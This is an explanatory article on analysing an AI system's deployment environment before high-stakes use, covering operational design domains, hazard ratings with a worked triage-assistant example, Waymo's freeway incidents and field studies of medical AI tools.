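# Analysing the deployment environment of an AI system before high-stakes use

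## What is a deployment environment, and who analyses it?

The deployment environment of an AI system consists of the users who work with it, the adversaries who might attack or misuse it, the infrastructure it connects to and the people it could hurt. Analysing that environment means identifying all of these before a hospital, grid operator, welfare office or military headquarters comes to rely on the system. The practice comes from safety engineering, which *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) dates to about 1950 and traces to the risks of space flight and some military equipment. Safety engineers assess a product in the setting where it will be used, whereas developers of general-purpose AI models do much of their testing without a specific setting in mind, because the same model may be used in thousands.

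A related term, deployment context, means a use case together with the specific environment in which the system is used. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use it in this sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the use case as part of the deployment environment. It helps to distinguish the use case from the environment, because two use cases in the same environment can carry very different risks.

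### One model, two jobs

Stix and colleagues illustrate this with two AI systems deployed in a military environment. One only scans archive documents and rewrites them in another alphabet, while the other forms part of active targeting. Stix and colleagues call only the targeting use high-stakes.

Suppose that the same language model does both jobs and garbles one name in a hundred in each. In the archive, a garbled name produces a catalogue entry that is hard to find, and a historian can correct it years later from the original page. In a targeting cell, where the model ranks possible targets from reports and intercepted messages, the same slip could put a stranger on the list, and the officer reading that list may have minutes. The test score is 99 per cent in both cases. A plausible map of the two jobs looks like this:

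| | Transliterating archives | Ranking targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Archivists, who can check the original | Analysts and commanders short of time |
| Adversaries | Few people with a reason to interfere | An enemy who gains by planting false signals |
| Infrastructure | A scanner and a document store | Sensor feeds, intelligence databases, command networks |
| Affected people | Readers of the catalogue and people named in the files | Anyone on the list or near a place on it |

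### Why a test score does not settle the matter

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between results in tests before release and behaviour in real use. In one study they report, researchers fine-tuned language models (trained them further on selected data) to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on benchmarks, the field's standardised tests, stayed close to those of more reliable models. The researchers did find the errors by testing for them, so the study is stronger evidence against ordinary benchmarks than against testing in general. Another study gives more direct evidence of the gap because it covers real use. Medical models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000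 real interactions.

Better tests would narrow the gap, but they would not close it if Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) are right, in *AI safety is not a model property*, that the missing information lies outside the model. Their main example is phishing. The email itself is ordinary, and the malicious part is the web page or attachment it points to, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, such as AI-made child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and they hold the claim less firmly for accidents and bias than for misuse. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), defends putting safeguards inside the model for some problems and in the system or its context for others. Both sides want some safeguards in the model, so the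 dispute is narrower than the titles suggest. Neither paper gives a reason to judge a model's use in a particular hospital by its score alone.

Engineers have met the same difficulty with much simpler parts. A car-industry standard lets them analyse a component before they know which vehicle it will go into. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* describes one such case, a flat electric motor, on which one of its authors advised. A manufacturer might fit a motor to every wheel, fit one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or fit motors only at the rear. McDermid and colleagues report that covering all possible arrangements is harder than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible arrangements than a motor.

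### The model, the system and the deployed system

Much confusion about "safe AI" comes from failing to distinguish the model, the system and the deployed system. The model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. The system is the model plus what engineers build around it, such as an interface, content filters, and connections to databases and other software. The deployed system also includes the operators, the people its outputs are about, the work instructions, and the organisation with its aims and pressures.

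Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that safety is a property only of the deployed system. Dobbe criticises the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, whose definition of a system stopped at components such as interfaces and filters. The objection is that, in practice, anyone who draws the boundary there will overlook remedies beyond it, such as staff training, protocols or a ban on certain uses. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues still leave operators out of their definition of a system, but they now define safety as being unlikely to cause harm rather than as avoiding harmful outputs.

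Dobbe also separates safety from reliability, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Engineers can measure the reliability of a single component, but that reliability guarantees less about safety than people expect. An accurate facial recognition system can be reliable and still do harm if a government uses it to persecute a minority. AI weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots get real-time measurements and train for sudden changes.

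The levels also affect each other. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists prompts, document retrieval, connections to tools and the user's own workflow among the strong influences on a model's behaviour. An evaluator who tests the model without these is therefore testing a different system from the one a nurse or caseworker will use.

### Developers, integrators and deployers

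A developer builds the model, an integrator builds it into a product or workflow, and a deployer puts the result to use. One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, a bank is both integrator and deployer if it rents a language model, builds a tool on it for sorting job applications, and gives the tool to its own recruiters.

European law divides the roles differently. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) defines a "provider" roughly as the body that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and a "deployer" as one that uses a system under its own authority. An integrator that builds a high-risk system on another firm's model counts as a "downstream provider". Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that the integrator bears final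 responsibility for compliance.

In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) prefer to speak of integrators because they think people forget them and blame failures on "design faults" or "user error". One of their examples is the Japanese navy's use of codes in 1942. Its officers repeated the same codewords for places, which enabled American cryptographers to work out that an attack on Midway was coming. Müller and colleagues attribute this to poor integration of the tool, in particular poor education of its users.

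Each role comes with a partial view. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose in training and how the model did in internal tests, and outsiders often know none of this. But developers see less of how their models are used. A few models underlie applications in health care, finance and education, and Bengio and colleagues find that developers struggle to keep track of the full range. A developer that hosts its own model can at least monitor queries, but not once others can download the model and run it themselves. How much a developer is allowed to learn about military customers is disputed.

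Integrators get a model from a download hub, a hosting company or directly from the developer, as *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) sets out. They know the product's specification and, if they do the job well, its future users. But *AI Supply Chains* (2025) points to their limited access to the models upstream, which they cannot test as they would their own. Deployers see conditions that nobody else sees, such as the night shift, the old network and the people at the counter, but they may know very little about the model. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), which deals with language models in emergencies, describes how the details of a model's development, already unclear, become even harder to find out once a third party has packaged the model into software and sold it.

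These gaps add up in recruitment. The hiring software that Punzi and colleagues examine extracts information from CVs, converts it into numbers, scores each applicant against the job and draws up a shortlist, from which a human recruiter chooses. If the developer of a bought-in model withholds technical details, the integrator may be unable to gather the evidence the law requires. The recruiter then struggles to oversee the scores, and the applicant bears the consequences. The integrator and deployer have to do most of the analysis of the environment because they are the ones who can see it, but they cannot finish it without the developer.

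### Hazard, threat and risk

A hazard is a condition that can lead a system to cause harm. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a syringe pump set to the wrong dosage rate. A sticking valve is a cause of this hazard, and the patient's overdose is the harm. Risk combines the probability that a hazard leads to harm with the severity of that harm. Analysts often write this as a product, R = p × s, even when they can only rank the two factors.

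A threat is a possible hostile act that targets or uses a system. For example, someone could break into the hospital network and change the dosage, which would create the same hazard as the valve did. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) uses the word more narrowly, for events that compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The wider sense also covers a fraudster who writes phishing emails with a model that nobody has tampered with.

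Safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, while security means protecting the system from threats in those surroundings. Khlaaf criticises AI researchers for using security methods to answer safety questions. A scoring scheme for software vulnerabilities measures how badly an attacker could damage a system, but not the harm the system does when it is working as specified and no one has attacked it, as when a benefits system turns away people who qualify. The two concerns overlap, because an attacker can manipulate a model into causing harm. Khlaaf proposes making the study of threats part of a wider safety assessment, which seems right for any setting where the system can hurt people without being attacked.

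### What makes a use high-stakes

Stix and colleagues give two criteria for a high-stakes deployment environment. Malfunctions must be reasonably expected to have severe effects, and the setting must have features, such as great complexity and little time to respond, that make a malfunction likely to set off a rapid cascade of failures. Malfunctions need not be more frequent than elsewhere. Their examples are critical national infrastructure, the military and AI research itself.

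EU legislators instead listed uses. The list, in Annex III of the AI Act, includes biometric identification, education, migration management and recruitment, and reflects concern for fundamental rights as well as health and safety. The rules for these uses have been postponed and will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

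The two approaches disagree about some important cases. Recruitment would probably not meet the cascade criterion, because a biased shortlist does not cause a regional blackout, and most welfare decisions would probably not meet it either. Stix and colleagues wrote their criteria for loss of control over AI systems, where cascades are the right thing to look for. The criterion is too narrow for a welfare office, where harm builds up through repetition. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop made this point about driving, saying that one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of cars that share a faulty decision-making system (*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, 2025).

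### The order of work

Published methods use different terms, but most follow roughly the same sequence of steps. McDermid and colleagues' example of the same humanoid robot in either a care home or a factory illustrates these steps.

1. State the purpose, concretely enough that people can tell when the system fails at it. This can be hard. Müller and colleagues observe that leaders who consult an AI system about going to war may want nothing more definite than good advice, and nobody can check afterwards what would have happened otherwise.
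2. Describe the surroundings: users, adversaries, infrastructure and affected people. In the care home the robot works close to frail residents who may move unpredictably. In the factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff.
3. Find the hazards and threats. Engineers reason backwards from a hazard, such as the robot gripping someone too hard, to its possible causes, and forwards from the failure of a part to its effects. They also ask whether the robot is safe when everything works as intended, and whether a fault could spread to connected systems.
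4. Rate them by probability and severity. For AI the probability is the weak point. In a sample entry for a language model with biased outputs, Khlaaf rates the likelihood "occasional", a band from one in a thousand to one in ten. Its upper end is a hundred times its lower end, and Khlaaf leaves the method for estimating likelihood to future research.
5. Set limits on use. The care home needs a cap on the force of the robot's grip and control software of high integrity. In the factory the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before maintenance starts and to restore it from a safe distance. Limits can also apply to affordances and permissions, meaning what the surroundings make it possible for a system to do and what it is authorised to do.
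6. Decide. In many established industries the developer presents a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for this use in this place, and someone independent checks it before a regulator approves. The answer can be no. Stix and colleagues would reject AI in direct control of nuclear weapons whatever the benefits and safeguards.
7. Review the analysis at fixed intervals and whenever the risks change.

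Bengio and colleagues present risk management as a cycle, and in practice a late finding often sends the analysts back to an earlier step. The division of roles also causes the most trouble during review. Traditional certification assumes that the approved configuration does not change. But an integrator that rents its model may learn that the developer has updated it, so the system in use is no longer the one the assessors approved.

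## How are the conditions of safe use written down?

After analysing a deployment environment, somebody has to write down the limits on use precisely enough for a buyer, an operator or a regulator to check them. The makers of self-driving cars have the most developed way of doing this. They write an operational design domain (ODD), which describes the conditions in which they have designed a system to work properly. If a car's ODD covers dry motorways in daylight, nobody has vouched for the car on a wet village street at night.

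### What a domain lists

The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard in which the engineering association SAE International defines levels of driving automation. A level 3 car needs a person ready to take over when conditions fall outside the domain, a level 4 car must handle that situation by itself, and a level 5 car would have no such limits. The British specification PAS 1883 and the international standard ISO 34503 turn the idea into a checklist with three headings. Scenery covers the road and its surroundings, including junctions and temporary roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the surrounding traffic and the vehicle's own speed.

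California's regulations have a shorter list: area, road type, speed range, environmental conditions and any other constraints. The robotaxi company Waymo filled it in with very little text, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) last approved the result in November 2025. The entries in Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) come to roughly this:

| Attribute | Waymo's approved limit |
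| --- | --- |
| Road type | Every type open to ride-hailing or delivery, including freeways, car parks and driveways |
| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain and fog, but no driverless operation when snow or ice widely covers the road |
| Time of day | All hours |
| Area | The part of California shown on a map |

An engineer can define a domain by listing the conditions it permits, with all others excluded, or by listing only the conditions it excludes. Waymo's filing mostly lists exclusions, which keeps it short but also permits any condition nobody thought to exclude. The filing doesn't mention closed lanes or roadworks, although the standards have a line for them.

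Engineers set the limits through testing. They draft a domain, work through scenarios inside it to find out what the system must be able to do, and widen the domain as evidence comes in. Waymo says it completes a validation process before sending driverless cars into any new area. Within the approved limits, it also keeps tighter ones for certain weather or road features, which it can change by the hour. These tighter limits largely determine where and when the cars drive, but the public document does not set them.

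A domain also needs a plan for what happens when the system leaves it. If a Waymo car meets conditions outside its current limits, its software should bring it to a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over and stopping. If a trained driver is on board, the software also alerts the driver, who may take over and continue the trip.

Stopping can be dangerous too. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash on a rainy morning in October 2025. A routing error had sent a Waymo onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the company had not qualified that car for freeways. The car stopped in the right-hand lane because the road had no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it. Just over two minutes later an SUV tried to do the same and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people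 in the truck complained of back pain. The freeway limit was sensible and the car stopped at it, but the stop created the hazard. A hospital tool can usually stop more easily, by handing the case back to a nurse, but only if a nurse is free.

### Khlaaf's extension to AI in general

Khlaaf proposed in 2023 that the builders and users of every kind of AI system should write such domains, though the paper reached a preprint server only in 2026. Khlaaf argues that the probability and severity of a risk both depend on what people use the system for. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses for any assessor to work through them all, so it makes more sense to assess one intended use at a time.

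Khlaaf uses aviation as a comparison. Regulators grant type certification to a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and they have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle for all purposes. Khlaaf considers it unproductive to assume that general models must first be evaluated for every conceivable task.

This argument for stating a purpose seems right, but following it could take a lot of work. One type certificate covers every airline that buys the aircraft, whereas Khlaaf wants a new assessment for each application of a model, even where the risks look alike, because their sources and consequences may differ. A company with forty uses for one model would need forty assessments. Some tests can be done without a particular use in mind, such as checking whether a model reproduces private data from its training. The argument allows such tests, provided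 that nobody treats them as a judgment of whether the model is safe.

Khlaaf's version of the domain has five categories:

- **Application or domain.** The field of use, from a starting list of 17 that includes health, law, and security and defence.
- **Users and agents.** This covers more people than the name suggests: those who operate the system, those it makes predictions about, those whose data went into it, and the workers who label that data. It also asks what a "human in the loop" is there for. Khlaaf borrows a list of possible roles, which includes correcting errors, slowing the process down and carrying responsibility, and complains that organisations often add a human without choosing any of them.
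- **Vector.** The part of the system through which a hazard or an attack can enter or spread, such as a sensor, the training data, the interface or the maintenance routine.
- **Protected characteristics.** Age, disability, language, race, migration status and others, because most of the known harms of AI fall disproportionately on protected groups.
- **Assets.** What the organisation could lose, including data, computing equipment, money and staff.

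Assessors look for hazards in each combination of categories. Khlaaf gives three sample entries. In the first, a skin cancer classifier misses cancers on darker skin because its training data contained too few examples. In the second, a faulty calculation produces a "not a number" value, which spreads to the speed limit in a driverless car's planning software and causes uncontrolled acceleration. In the third, labelling hateful text causes a worker lasting distress before anyone has used the product.

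A car's ODD, such as Waymo's table, contains limits that the car can be inside or outside, while Khlaaf's categories are closer to prompts for finding hazards. "Race" and "money", for example, are not conditions of operation. A deployer who has filled in all five categories still has to turn the answers into limits. There are also many combinations to consider. With the application fixed, Khlaaf's starting lists contain 16 kinds of user or agent, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets, which makes 2,128 combinations before anyone adds the vectors. No hospital will discuss them all, so the quality of the result depends on which ones the assessors skip.

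The idea has had some uptake outside the car industry. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser et al., 2025) makes writing an ODD one of two steps that should come before the design of any high-risk system, along with checking data quality. Its list is closer to an engineer's specification, and includes the physical and digital environment, the region with its laws and culture, the sources of data, the tasks, and technical constraints such as response time and energy use. The paper also requires a system to detect input far from anything in its training data, and then to warn the user or decline to answer. Khlaaf's categories lack this important requirement.

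### How York's guidance fills in the form

Any of these lists is easy to get wrong when filled in at a desk. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, a page of practical guidance for health care, recommends that designers describe clinical work as staff really do it ("work-as-done"), not as it appears in the procedures ("work-as-imagined"). The description should cover routine operation, emergencies and other exceptional situations, and maintenance and inspection. For each scenario, designers record what the software and its users have to do and in what order, what information they need, how they communicate, and what else the users are busy with at the time. That last item is easy to forget, but an infusion pump that has been running by itself may need a nurse when a patient unexpectedly gets worse, and the nurse may be at another bed.

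Hierarchical Task Analysis, one of two techniques cited in the guidance, breaks a goal into smaller goals and joins them with plans. A plan can be a fixed sequence, a set of steps in any order, or a loop, such as "repeat the measurement until the reading is stable, then ask for a suggestion". The analyst stops when the steps are too simple to be worth splitting.

Analysts using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) instead examine functions, such as taking a history or calling an interpreter, and how much each one varies on an ordinary day. They look for bad outcomes that arise when several normal variations coincide. A slow handover, a late interpreter and a full waiting room are each unremarkable, but together they can leave a sick patient unseen for an hour. FRAM therefore suits hospitals well, though an analyst has to know the ward to use it. The guidance gives no rule for how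 many scenarios are enough.

### A worked example: a triage assistant

Suppose an emergency department wants software to help with triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. A nurse types in the patient's complaint, the software adds vital signs from a monitor and suggests a priority from 1 to 5, and the nurse accepts or overrules the suggestion. Software that recommends while a person decides is called a decision-support system. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

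| Category | First draft of the domain | Narrowed domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application | Priority suggestions for adults who walk into one emergency department, day and night | Unchanged |
| Users and agents | Triage nurses, who decide, and patients, whom the decision concerns | Unchanged |
| Vector | Typed notes, and vital signs that arrive over the hospital network | No suggestion unless the vital signs are less than ten minutes old |
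| Protected characteristics | Patients of any language, with a translation app where necessary | Only patients who share a language with the nurse; the others see a nurse and an interpreter, without the assistant |
| Assets | Patient records, the network, nurses' time | The same, plus interpreters' time |

The first draft yields two hazards. An observer on a real shift would see nurses passing a phone with a translation app across the desk. In the translation hazard, the app renders "pressure in the chest" as "tiredness", and the assistant places a patient with a heart attack low in the queue. The outage hazard comes from a maintenance scenario. While technicians have the network down, the assistant uses vital signs from a patient's earlier visit and displays its suggestion as usual.

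Each hazard now needs a severity and a probability. Khlaaf uses four severity categories adapted from a US military safety standard. Category 1, catastrophic, includes death and permanent total disability. Category 2, critical, includes serious errors that affect many people. Category 3 covers injury or serious error for a few people, and category 4 covers errors with no lasting harm. Probability runs from A (frequent) through B (probable), C (occasional) and D (remote) to E (improbable). The number and letter together form the hazard risk index, so 1A is the worst rating and 4E the mildest.

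Khlaaf's paper gives figures only for the "occasional" band already mentioned (one in a thousand to one in ten). This example assumes ranges for the others: "frequent" is above one in two, "probable" is one in ten to one in two, "remote" is one in a million to one in a thousand, and "improbable" is below one in a million.

The hospital tests the assistant on 2,000 past cases in which staff used a translation app. In 8 of them, the assistant gives a dangerously low priority and the reviewing nurse accepts it. This is a rate of 4 in 1,000, which falls in band C. A patient could die, so the severity is 1 and the index is 1C.

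For the outage hazard, suppose that the network is down 1 per cent of the time and that during an outage one patient in five gets a seriously wrong suggestion which the nurse accepts. The probability per patient is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, again band C. An outage affects everybody in the waiting room, so the assessors choose severity 2, and the index is 2C. (They could argue for 1, since one of those patients might die. Khlaaf's categories leave a good deal to judgement.)

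Now the hospital narrows the domain. Excluding the translated cases does not bring their risk to zero, because on some nights somebody will use the assistant for them anyway. Write *p* for the original probability and *q* for the share of excluded cases that slip through. The new probability among these patients is then

*p′* = *p* × *q*

If one excluded case in 50 is still let through, *p′* is 0.004 × 0.02 = 0.00008, or 8 in 100,000, and the hazard drops to band D. For the outage hazard, the software compares the latest reading's timestamp with the clock and withholds its suggestion if the reading is too old. If that check fails once in 100 times, the probability falls to 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.00002.

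| Hazard | First draft | Narrowed domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | 4 in 1,000: **1C** | 8 in 100,000: **1D** |
| Outage | 2 in 1,000: **2C** | 2 in 100,000: **2D** |

Narrowing the domain makes a missed heart attack rarer but no less severe, and how much rarer depends entirely on *q*. If staff on a crowded night shift use the assistant for half of the excluded patients, the translation hazard stays at 1C, at 2 in 1,000, even though the written rule has not changed. The rating improves only if *q* is below a quarter. The outage limit is easier to trust because a computer can check a clock, whereas the language limit depends on a tired nurse noticing a problem and accepting a slower procedure.

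The letter rating also depends on which patients the assessors count. If one patient in ten needs translation, the original rate of 4 in 1,000 among those patients becomes 4 in 10,000 among all patients. That rate falls in band D, so the hospital would have improved its rating without changing anything. Khlaaf's insistence on protected characteristics helps here because it leads assessors to rate the hazard for the people who face it. The exclusion may also make these patients wait longer for an interpreter, and that delay belongs in the hazard table as a new entry.

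The probabilities also have a more basic problem. Khlaaf points out that software fails systematically, while hardware often fails at random. A valve sticks now and then, but a mistranslated phrase will be wrong every time a patient uses it. The hospital's figure of 4 in 1,000 therefore holds only while patients arrive with the same mix of languages and complaints and nobody updates the translation app. Khlaaf's own template rates the skin cancer hazard 2B (critical and probable), with no calculation behind the B.

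The index also does not rank every pair of hazards, such as one rated 1D and another rated 2C, or specify which ratings are good enough for the hospital to start using the system. Khlaaf says to add mitigations and rate again until no undesirable risk remains, which leaves the hospital to decide what is undesirable. The index does at least put the assumptions in writing, so a sceptical nurse can object to *q*.

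### Waymo on the freeway

In April and May 2026, 13 Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones, which shows what can happen when *q* is too high. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes six that passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix and seven that drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day. The software had either failed to recognise the zones or prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo halted freeway driving, began updating the software on 3,871 cars, and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

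From 1 October another 11 cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). On 6 November Waymo narrowed its operating scope to keep its cars away from freeway closures. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that road crews had closed with cones.

By then the California DMV was considering two other incidents. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes how three Waymo cars entered an active closure near Burlingame on 5 November, and how another tried the next day to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended commercial freeway rides in every market where it offered them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends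 all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

A limit that keeps cars away from closures works only if a person or system detects the closure in time. According to Infobae, this is hard because the cars rely on detailed maps made in advance, and a sudden change to the road creates a mismatch between the map and what the sensors detect. The cars then have to use lasers and cameras to interpret shifted cones, temporary barriers and workers' hand signals. Waymo can add a planned closure to the map the day before, but it cannot do that for cones that a crew set out an hour ago. This is a likely reason why the narrower limits failed on 9 November, even though nobody on those freeways was trying to deceive the cars, as an enemy would.

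A system can also fail after it detects a hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that, on faster roads, a Waymo car could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and then slow down without stopping. Waymo's interim remedy, in place by 20 April according to NHTSA, was again to narrow the operating scope, with tighter weather limits and updated maps. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes another failure, in which a car correctly followed a police officer's directions at a junction but was then in a collision when something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

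The ODD as a method doesn't deserve all the blame, because Waymo's approved domain included every freeway at every speed and hour, and so ruled out very little. A domain without freeways would have avoided all 24 incursions, and the DMV has now imposed more or less that limit. It is crude, but software can check the type of road against a map far more easily than it can interpret a row of cones. The check can still fail, as it did with the car that stopped near the Golden Gate Bridge.

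Waymo reports that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, or 841 fewer, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). This implies about 185 such crashes, compared with roughly 1,025 expected for human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, studied about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024 and found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

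But these comparisons are about city streets. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) explains that Waymo's researchers compared its cars with human drivers mainly on surface roads. The insurers' study covers a period before Waymo offered highway rides, and half of its Waymo crashes happened on streets with limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. A car can be much safer than a person across millions of ordinary miles and still be dangerous to a road crew behind a line of cones. An average over the whole domain is almost no guide to the risk in a rare condition at its edge, just as the hospital's average over all patients hid the risk to those who needed a translator.

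Before the DMV lifts its ban, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, CBS News reports. A lower average crash rate would not meet that condition. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem when it announced the recall on 20 November.

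## How do analysts find out who will use the system and how?

In the triage example, the risk to patients who needed a translator depended on how often nurses used the assistant for them despite the rule. The hospital cannot estimate this from the entry "triage nurses".

Analysts therefore try to learn what people type into a system, what else they are doing at the time and what they do with the answer. They watch and interview staff, break a job into steps and run trials with the people who will do it. After release, they can also study records of real conversations. (Some users mean harm, and finding them takes other methods.)

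### Watching the work

Google's 2020 field study of eye screening in Thailand is a clear example of observers finding what accuracy tests had missed, although the system was much simpler than today's models. Diabetic retinopathy can cause blindness if it isn't caught early, and Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, a process that could take ten weeks. Google's system could give a result in under ten minutes with more than 90 per cent accuracy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

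Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. They found that nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of their images because the quality was too low. Each rejection meant that a patient had to go to another clinic on another day. The system also had to upload every image, and one clinic with a slow connection screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

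Google's engineers had good reason to make the system reject poor images, since a blur can hide signs of disease. The remedy was to change the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel, as Beede describes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020). A separate study of 7,651 Thai patients, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, put the system's accuracy for sight-threatening disease at 94.7 per cent. The model therefore read images well outside the laboratory, but the accuracy figure gave no information about the queues.

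Interviews alone would probably have missed some of this, because a nurse who works in a dim room every day may not think to mention the light. Staff may follow procedures more carefully in front of a visitor, so observation can mislead too. Repeated visits help, and Beede's team kept returning for eight months. It also helps to follow one patient from arrival to departure, to come on nights and weekends, and to ask afterwards about every shortcut.

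### Breaking a consultation into steps

Hierarchical Task Analysis organises such notes by splitting a goal into smaller goals. It can be applied to visits at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, where a tool called AI Consult uses a language model to check a clinician's entries in the electronic record during the visit. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may ignore, and the clinician must acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the visits in enough detail for a short, simplified analysis.

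The goal is to assess and treat a walk-in patient. The plan is to do steps 1 to 5 in order, skipping step 3 if the patient needs no tests.

1. Record the vital signs and the main complaint.
2. Take a history, examine the patient and write the notes.
3. Order tests and read the results.
4. Enter a diagnosis.
5. Settle the treatment.

The analyst then splits any step where a mistake could do harm into smaller steps. The plan for step 5 is to do its smaller steps in order, returning to 5.2 after any change to the prescription.

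| Step | What it depends on | What Penda learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.1 Enter the medicines | The patient is still in the room | Some clinicians wrote up visits later, when the patient might already have the medicines |
| 5.2 Wait for the colour | A reply within seconds | Replies slowed down when many clinicians used the tool at once |
| 5.3 Read any red alert | Red is rare enough to take seriously | An early version showed red for gaps in the history that were normal at Penda |
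| 5.4 Change the prescription or keep it | The clinic stocks the alternative | Clinicians wanted advice that took account of locally available drugs |
| 5.5 Explain the plan and send the patient to the pharmacy | The check is over | Clinicians found it awkward to take back what they had just told a patient |

Penda first planned to run the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, which would put 5.5 before 5.2 in this outline. Testing exposed this problem, and the check now runs whenever the clinician leaves a field on the screen. Testing also showed that the green tick was necessary, because without it clinicians sat waiting in case an alert was coming. Penda's staff discovered the slow replies only after launch, by shadowing clinicians at every clinic, and engineers then cut the average wait to under three seconds.

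The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is better than a list of steps at showing problems that arise between people, because the analyst traces which functions depend on which others and where ordinary variations could coincide. At a clinic like Penda's, the functions include writing the notes, returning the alert and handing out the medicines. On a busy afternoon, the clinician may type late, the software may slow down and the pharmacist may hurry, so a warning about a drug could arrive after the patient has left with it.

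If each of these happened independently in one visit in ten, all three would coincide in one visit in a thousand. But a full waiting room causes all of them, so the true figure could be close to one in ten. An analyst who rates each hazard separately, as in the hospital's hazard table, would miss this.

### Trials with real users

Researchers at the University of Oxford measured how much a language model's results depend on the person using it. They tested three models on written scenarios covering ten medical conditions, then randomly assigned 1,298 members of the public to work through the scenarios with one of the models or with any other method, usually a search engine. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that the models alone identified the condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. People with search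 engines identified it in more than 40 per cent, as Science News reports in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The models alone chose the right action, such as calling a doctor, in more than 56 per cent of cases, and people using them did so in about 44 per cent.

The models sometimes gave wrong or misleading answers, but most of the loss came from the conversation. People gave out information bit by bit, and some ignored a correct diagnosis. In a scenario about bleeding around the brain, one volunteer told GPT-4o about having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and it correctly advised seeking help immediately. Another called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room.

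These volunteers were acting out scenarios, and the models date from late 2024. A newer Google study with real symptoms suggests that better design can recover part of the loss. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five chat programs built on the same model. One let the user lead the conversation, and the other four interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis. The interviewing programs were on average about 28 per cent more accurate, with an answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top five. It made little difference whether they asked a doctor's standard questions or chose their own.

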